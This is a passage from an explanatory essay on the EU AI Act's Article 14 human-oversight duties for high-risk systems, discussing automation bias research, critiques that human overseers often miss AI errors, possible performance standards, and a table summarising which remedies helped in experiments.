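Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or work as part of a medical device. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, described in the Act as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

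These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring programs, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's approach is nearly the reverse of the English presumption that a computer was working properly, because it is designed for machines that may fail and users who may not notice.

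Critics object that requiring people to oversee a system doesn't make them able to do it. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do what such policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to use and leave the overseer to take the blame. The heart-sound trial supports the first part of this argument. Its participants had medical training, knew how accurate the system was supposed to be and could overrule it whenever they liked, yet few noticed that it had stopped working. Skitka and colleagues also found that teaching participants about automation bias had no effect on omission errors.

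Article 14 requires more than awareness of automation bias. It puts the main duty on the provider, who can change the system, and it requires that overseers be able to detect malfunctions. If trials show that they can't, the provider has to add a feature that lets them, such as an alarm that compares the program's answers with doctors' first answers. In this way, a legal duty can give overseers an ability they lacked. Even when overseers miss some errors, they can still hear an applicant's objection or take responsibility for a decision.

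This reply is convincing only if somebody measures whether the oversight works, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was 90% reliable and the second once its reliability had dropped. Before a system goes on sale, a regulator could ask for results like these from tests that include planted errors and the sort of people who will use the system.

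In one area the Act already requires more than awareness. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Experiments with crews suggest that the requirement to check separately is the part to enforce. Two officers looking at the same screen, with the program's match already on it, may both check whether the faces could be the same person without looking for differences.

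### Remedies and mechanisms

In the table, "helped", "mixed" and "no effect" summarise experimental evidence, and a dash means that the studies described here provide none for that combination. "Slanted advice" means advice that favours one group or opinion.

| | Omission errors | Commission errors | Anchoring | Designers' assumptions | Slanted advice | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
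| **Answering first, or other forcing** | – | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | – |
| **Accuracy figure and confidence light** | – | Helped | – | – | – | – |
| **Warnings or training** | No effect | Helped | – | – | No effect | – |
| **Seeing the aid fail** | – | Helped | – | – | – | – |
| **Second crew member** | No effect | No effect | – | – | – | – |
| **Accountability** | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | – | – |
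| **Explanations** | – | Mixed | – | – | Helped, with a simulated AI | – |
| **Information instead of commands** | – | Helped | – | – | – | – |
| **Editable steps and assumptions** | – | – | – | Helped | – | – |
| **Arguments for both sides** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Feedback from independent results** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
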